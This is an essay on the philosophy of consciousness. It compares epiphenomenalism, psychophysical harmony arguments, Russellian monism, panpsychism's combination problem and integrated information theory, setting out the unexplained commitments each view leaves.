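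Epiphenomenalists accept that experiences do not cause actions, a view that T. H. Huxley made widely known in the nineteenth century. They can explain why experiences seem to cause actions by saying that a brain process causes both. Similarly, an electrical discharge produces both the flash of lightning and the thunder, and someone unaware of the discharge might well think that the flash caused the thunder.

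### Reports that experience does not cause

According to the encyclopedia, epiphenomenalism implies that the sight of a charging lion has nothing directly to do with how a person responds. Its implications for what people say about experience are even stranger. Suppose Ann says, "I am having an experience of red." According to the epiphenomenalist, her experience played no part in producing those words. Cal, who has the same brain signals as Ann but no experience, would say the same thing for the same reasons but would be wrong, so Ann seems to be right only by luck.

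An epiphenomenalist can answer that a person's report of an experience is reliable because the laws of nature ensure that anyone in that brain state has the experience. The experience need not cause the report. Similarly, falling pressure both moves a barometer's needle and brings a storm, so the reading is a good sign of the storm even though the storm doesn't cause it. However, sailors learned to trust barometers by comparing readings with storms, and nobody can compare reports with experiences in that way. Any judgment about whether they matched would itself be a brain process that the experiences did not influence.

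The epiphenomenalist may say instead that Ann knows her experience simply by having it. This seems right, but on this view the knowledge could not affect what she says or writes. Books defending epiphenomenalism would therefore contain the same words even if their authors had never experienced anything.

### Psychophysical harmony

Even if the laws make Ann's reports reliable, one can ask why the laws pair her brain states with experiences that make the reports true. *Psychophysical Harmony*, by Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett, discusses this puzzle and describes a machine that prints words and makes sounds. If the machine always crunches before printing HIGH and hums before printing RISING, a common cause inside it is enough to explain the pattern. If it instead makes a high sound before printing HIGH and a rising sound before printing RISING, the fit between the words and the sounds needs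 a further explanation.

People's reports fit their experiences in a similar way. Ben's do too, since his word "reddish" plausibly refers to whatever look tomatoes have for him. But other reports could easily have been false. Suppose the laws had swapped the looks of orange and blue things without changing anything in the brain. People would still say that a tomato looks more like an orange than like the sky, and they would be wrong.

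Experiences also fit what people do. Injury produces a brain state that makes a person pull away, and this state goes with pain, which is a good reason to pull away. The laws could conceivably have paired that state with pleasure, so that people fled from pleasure and happily hurt those they loved. The brain state that shapes Ann's hand to grasp something round goes with an experience of something round, but it could have gone with an experience of a triangle or of random static.

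Natural selection can explain why animals have a state that makes them avoid injury, but not why that state hurts. If experiences have no effects, selection cannot favour one over another. If they do have effects, selection can favour animals with useful experiences, but it does not explain the psychophysical laws that link those experiences to physical states.

Interactionism, the view that experiences affect the physical world, does not by itself explain why experiences fit the behavior they cause. The laws might have given pain the power to make people approach whatever was hurting them. Hedda Hassel Mørch argues that this is inconceivable, because pain can only dispose someone to try to avoid it. Cutter and Crummett find this plausible for mental effects such as trying, but not for bodily ones. They see no contradiction in a pain that directly puts out a candle on the other side of the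 world. Bradford Saad proposes a basic law by which an experience causes whatever physical state is the most fitting response to it. This would explain the fit, but no known law of physics refers to what is fitting.

One way to avoid the puzzle about pain is to hold that pain is bad only because of what it makes people do. Cutter and Crummett reply that a mind without a body would still be in a bad state if its experience were exactly like that of someone under torture. That is hard to deny if such a mind is possible, but many physicalists would say it is impossible.

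Cutter and Crummett conclude that the harmony is evidence for a God who values it. In their illustration, someone starts out thinking theism a tenth as probable as atheism. If harmony is fifty times more likely given theism, that person should end up thinking theism five times as probable as atheism. But the figure of fifty depends on how likely harmonious laws would be without a God, and there is no agreed way to assign probabilities to possible laws of nature. Counting the mappings we can imagine is a poor guide to these probabilities. If Chalmers's double-aspect law held, for instance, true judgments of similarity would follow from it and would not be a separate coincidence. His law would not explain the fit between pain and avoidance so easily, because a world with pain and pleasure swapped might have the same structure.

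Physicalists have a simpler answer. If pain is the state that makes people avoid injury, neither could occur without the other. Cutter and Crummett object that physicalism in general is only the claim that pain is some physical or functional state, which gives no reason to expect it to be the avoidance state in particular. This objection is fair against physicalists who accept the explanatory gap, but it fails against those who think that making people avoid things is part of what it means for a state to be pain. They would say that anyone who understood the concept of pain could expect the harmony between pain and avoidance.

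### Russellian monism

Another way to treat experience as fundamental is to place it inside the physical world. In the 1920s Bertrand Russell and the physicist Arthur Eddington observed that physics describes how things are related but not what they are in themselves. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with mass and charge. A physicist can say how charge makes an electron behave, but not what charge is apart from that behaviour. Similarly, the rules of chess specify how a bishop moves but not whether it is made of wood or ivory.

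Russellian monists hold that physical things have an intrinsic nature, and that experience either is this nature or arises from it. In the panpsychist version, even an electron has extremely simple experience. In the other version, electrons have intrinsic properties that produce experience in the right arrangement but are not themselves experiences. Philosophers call these properties protophenomenal. Chalmers raised the idea in 1995 as a speculation.

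Russellian monism offers an answer to the causal argument. On this view, when a brain process causes Ann to say "red", her experience belongs to the intrinsic nature of that process, so it is not a second cause beside the physical one. There is no inner observer either, since the experience is what the process is in itself. Neuroscientists who measure the process learn only about its structure and effects. A Russellian monist would expect the visitor to Leibniz's mill to see only parts pushing one another, because looking at something reveals only how it affects the eyes and instruments.

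One could deny that things have any nature beyond their relations. Chalmers replies that the world would then be "pure causal flux", with nothing for the causal relations to relate. That picture is odd but consistent with physics.

The view may also give the character of an experience little causal role. If some other quality had been the intrinsic nature of charge, electrons would have moved in the same way. If pleasure had been the intrinsic nature of the brain process that pulls a hand from a flame, the hand would still have moved. Cutter and Crummett therefore think the puzzle of harmony remains on this view.

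### The combination problem

The main objection to panpsychism is the combination problem, which is to explain how simple experiences could add up to a complex one such as Ann's. The objection goes back at least to William James, who in 1890 imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence. However hard each man thinks of his word, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence.

When Ann looks at the tomato, a single subject sees something both red and round. Suppose one tiny subject in her brain experiences redness without shape and another experiences roundness without colour. It doesn't follow that anybody experiences a round red thing, and adding millions more tiny subjects doesn't seem to help. We can apparently conceive of all these subjects existing without Ann's experience. Property dualists use a similar claim about zombies to argue that physical facts don't explain experience.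 A panpsychist who accepts that argument must worry that tiny experiences don't explain Ann's either.

The variety of experienced qualities is also a problem. Physicists recognise only a few basic properties, such as mass, charge and spin. A painter can mix many colours from a few pigments, but mixing colours never produces a smell. Similarly, if each basic property has a single quality as its nature, it is hard to see how they could together yield the look of red, the smell of ammonia and the sound of middle C.

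Ann's visual experience also differs in structure from her visual cortex. She sees the tomato as a smooth red expanse, but her visual cortex is a folded sheet of separate cells, each containing an enormous number of particles. If the experience is the intrinsic nature of those cells and particles, the panpsychist has to explain why the experience isn't grainy and folded.

Protophenomenal properties are not experiences, so their defender does not have to explain how tiny subjects combine. But it is then unclear how these properties produce experience, which is almost Levine's original question. The defender can say that we know too little about them to judge what they could produce. This may be true, but it leaves the question unanswered. A panpsychist might instead propose basic laws linking certain arrangements of tiny experiences to a larger one. Such laws would be as unexplained as Chalmers's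 psychophysical laws.

### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, avoids combining small experiences into large ones. Tononi starts from features he takes every experience to have, such as being unified, specific and structured, and then asks what a physical system must be like to match them. In *Consciousness and the Overton Window of Science, Part II*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the theory an outlier, because computational theories such as the global neuronal workspace belong to a project that aims to dissolve the hard problem rather than solve it.

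As Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrated information theory*, the theory measures how much the present state of a whole system reveals about its states one step earlier and one step later, beyond what its parts reveal when the system is divided. A system is conscious only if it scores higher on this measure than every other system that overlaps with it. The smaller systems within the conscious part of Ann's brain therefore have no experiences of their own to combine while that part is conscious. But this also makes her consciousness depend on her surroundings. If that part of her brain came to belong to a larger system with a higher score, her own experience would end, even if nothing within that part had changed.

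The theory's central claim is that an experience is identical with a cause–effect structure, which specifies how the parts of a system constrain its past and future states and how those constraints overlap. Its best-developed example is visual space. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* divides the visual field into "spots", which are regions of any size that a person could pick out. Proponents of the theory look for a causal counterpart to each spot.

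A row of five units, A to E, gives a simplified example. Each unit affects its neighbours and they affect it. The set BCD counts as a part of the structure because nobody can divide it without cutting a connection and losing information about what it will do next. The set AC doesn't count, because A and C have no direct connection to cut. Of the 31 sets that one can form from five units, only the 15 without gaps count, including the single units. They stand in the same relations as spots along a line:

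| Relation | In visual space | In the row of units |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A region contains a smaller one | BCD includes BC |
| Connection | Two regions overlap in a third | BCD and DE share D |
| Fusion | Two overlapping regions make up a larger one | BCD and DE make up BCDE |

Distance also has a counterpart in the size of the smallest gapless set that includes both units. That set has two members for A and B, and all five for A and E. Andrew Haun and Tononi extended the account to two-dimensional grids, which resemble the connections in early visual cortex, and the overlaps matched those among regions of the visual field. In a chain whose connections run only one way, each set has its cause and its effect in different units, and according to the theory, the resulting structure is the feeling of time passing.

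This goes further than correlating one brain signal with one experience, because the same few relations account for size, location, distance and boundaries. It also leads to unusual predictions. Damage to part of the visual cortex should leave a hole in perceived space and also warp the space around it. Researchers are now testing this prediction. An inactive neuron should contribute to the experience if it is able to fire, but not if it has been disabled.

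Many things have the same pattern of relations as visual space. Suppose five households live along a street, and any run of adjacent households can form a committee. The committees include, overlap and fuse just as the sets of units do, yet nobody thinks the street has an experience of space. A defender of the theory can fairly answer that the committees are not the cause–effect structure of a highly integrated system. But then the causal integration, rather than the match with visual space, must make a structure an experience, and the match does not explain how it could.

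The account also explains little so far about how the tomato's colour looks. The theory's supporters expect small, tightly interconnected groups of neurons to specify a structure, called a kernel, for each colour. Hendren and colleagues admit that the kernel is "just a placeholder for now". They hope similarity ratings like those Kawakita and colleagues collected will help them find its structure.

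The theory does stop the inner-perceiver regress, because it holds that the cause–effect structure is the experience, so nothing has to read it. A footnote in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024) describes the triggering of a large cause–effect structure as "interpretation in the light of past adaptations", which may suggest an interpreter, but the theory doesn't require one.

### Does the identity explain anything?

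Critics of integrated information theory (IIT) disagree about what is wrong with it. In 2025 a group signing itself "IIT-Concerned" objected, among other things, that the theory implies panpsychism. Barrett and colleagues reply that every position on consciousness looks implausible on close inspection. They read the theory as dividing all of space and time among conscious systems, nearly all of which have almost no experience. Other writers disagree about whether the theory explains experience or just treats it as identical with something else without explaining it.

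Hendren and colleagues accept that a "brute identity" would not satisfy anyone, and think that theories that start from physics can offer nothing better. They argue that their own theory differs because it starts from experience, describes its structure, and then translates that description into causal terms. The idea of structure is supposed to connect experience with the causal description and make the identity intuitive.

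Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to explain subjective experience*, find a tension in this strategy. The theory treats experience as what exists most fundamentally, and defines physical existence as the power to affect and be affected, as a conscious observer would judge it. Yet it also aims to account for experience in physical terms. If the physical description depends on experience, it is unclear how it could explain experience. They also criticize the theory for relying on introspection without using the methods phenomenologists have developed for studying experience, and they suggest that mathematical or other non-mechanistic explanations might suit the theory better.

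Later in 2026, in *The consciousness-first commitment of integrated information theory*, Hendren answered criticism of the identity by comparing it with "water is H₂O". He holds that H₂O explains water because we presume that H₂O exists more fundamentally than water. He thinks experience is a special case because we know directly that it exists and only infer anything beyond it, so we should change our standards of explanation.

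Being certain that an experience exists does not explain its character, though Hendren is right that people can be more certain of their experiences than of their neurons. In Levine's example of boiling water, the explanation satisfies us because we can derive the boiling from facts about molecules, whichever is more fundamental. Integrated information theory allows a similar derivation only once we accept that an experience is identical to a structure. If Ann's experience of space is the structure of a grid, we can see why one region seems to include another, but not yet why the structure of a grid should feel like anything.

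The identity also faces a more practical difficulty. According to Barrett and colleagues, the theory's formulas require the probability of a system's next state given only its present state. In the usual models of the brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones, so the formulas give no definite result. Nobody has computed the theory's quantities for any real physical system. The analysis of space avoids this problem because it uses toy systems in which one can tell from the connections alone which sets count. For a real brain, though, the theory identifies experience with something that is not yet fully defined.

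Barrett and colleagues also distinguish a strong version of the theory, which asserts the identity universally, from a weak one, which seeks only measures that help explain experience in particular conditions. The best evidence fits both. When researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse, the electrical response is more varied and widespread in conscious people than in people under anaesthesia or in deep sleep. Clinicians have used this difference to assess patients with brain injuries. A property dualist would also expect the difference if a psychophysical law linked integration to experience.

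### Comparing the brute facts

Each view leaves something unexplained:

| View | What it accepts without explanation |
|---|---|
| Physicalism that accepts the gap | That a particular physical state is the look of red |
| Epiphenomenalism | The laws by which brain states produce experiences, and why these make people's reports true |
| Interactionist property dualism | Laws in both directions, and why experiences have fitting effects |
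| Russellian monism | Which intrinsic natures physical things have, and how they yield a person's experience |
| Integrated information theory | That a certain kind of cause–effect structure is an experience |

How much follows from a law or identity matters more than its length. A physicalist who needs a separate identity for every colour is no better off than a dualist who needs a separate law for each. Chalmers's double-aspect law and the identity in integrated information theory would each cover every experience with one principle, but neither yet explains why a tomato looks red rather than green.

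General principles also apply to things that nobody had in mind when proposing them. Chalmers's law may imply that thermostats have experience. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a grid of inactive logic gates, if large enough, could reach any score on integrated information theory's measure of the quantity of consciousness. Barrett and colleagues answer that the grid would experience empty, unchanging space, which is very little however high the score. This makes the result less alarming, but the theory still attributes an experience to a grid in which nothing is happening.

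*How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* describes a further commitment of integrated information theory, that only conscious systems "truly" exist and everything else exists at best from the perspective of some conscious entity. On that view, Ann's experience of the tomato exists in its own right, but the tomato as a whole presumably does not. This is a serious drawback for a theory of perception, which is supposed to explain how people perceive things that exist whether or not anyone is looking.

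Epiphenomenalists accept everything physics has found but have to deny that seeing a tomato as red ever led anyone to call it red. Interactionists can say that it did, but they have to give up causal closure. Physicalists and Russellian monists have a considerable advantage because they can keep both causal closure and the influence of experience on what people say. To keep both, physicalists rely on an identity that nobody has made intelligible, and Russellian monists need a solution to the combination problem.
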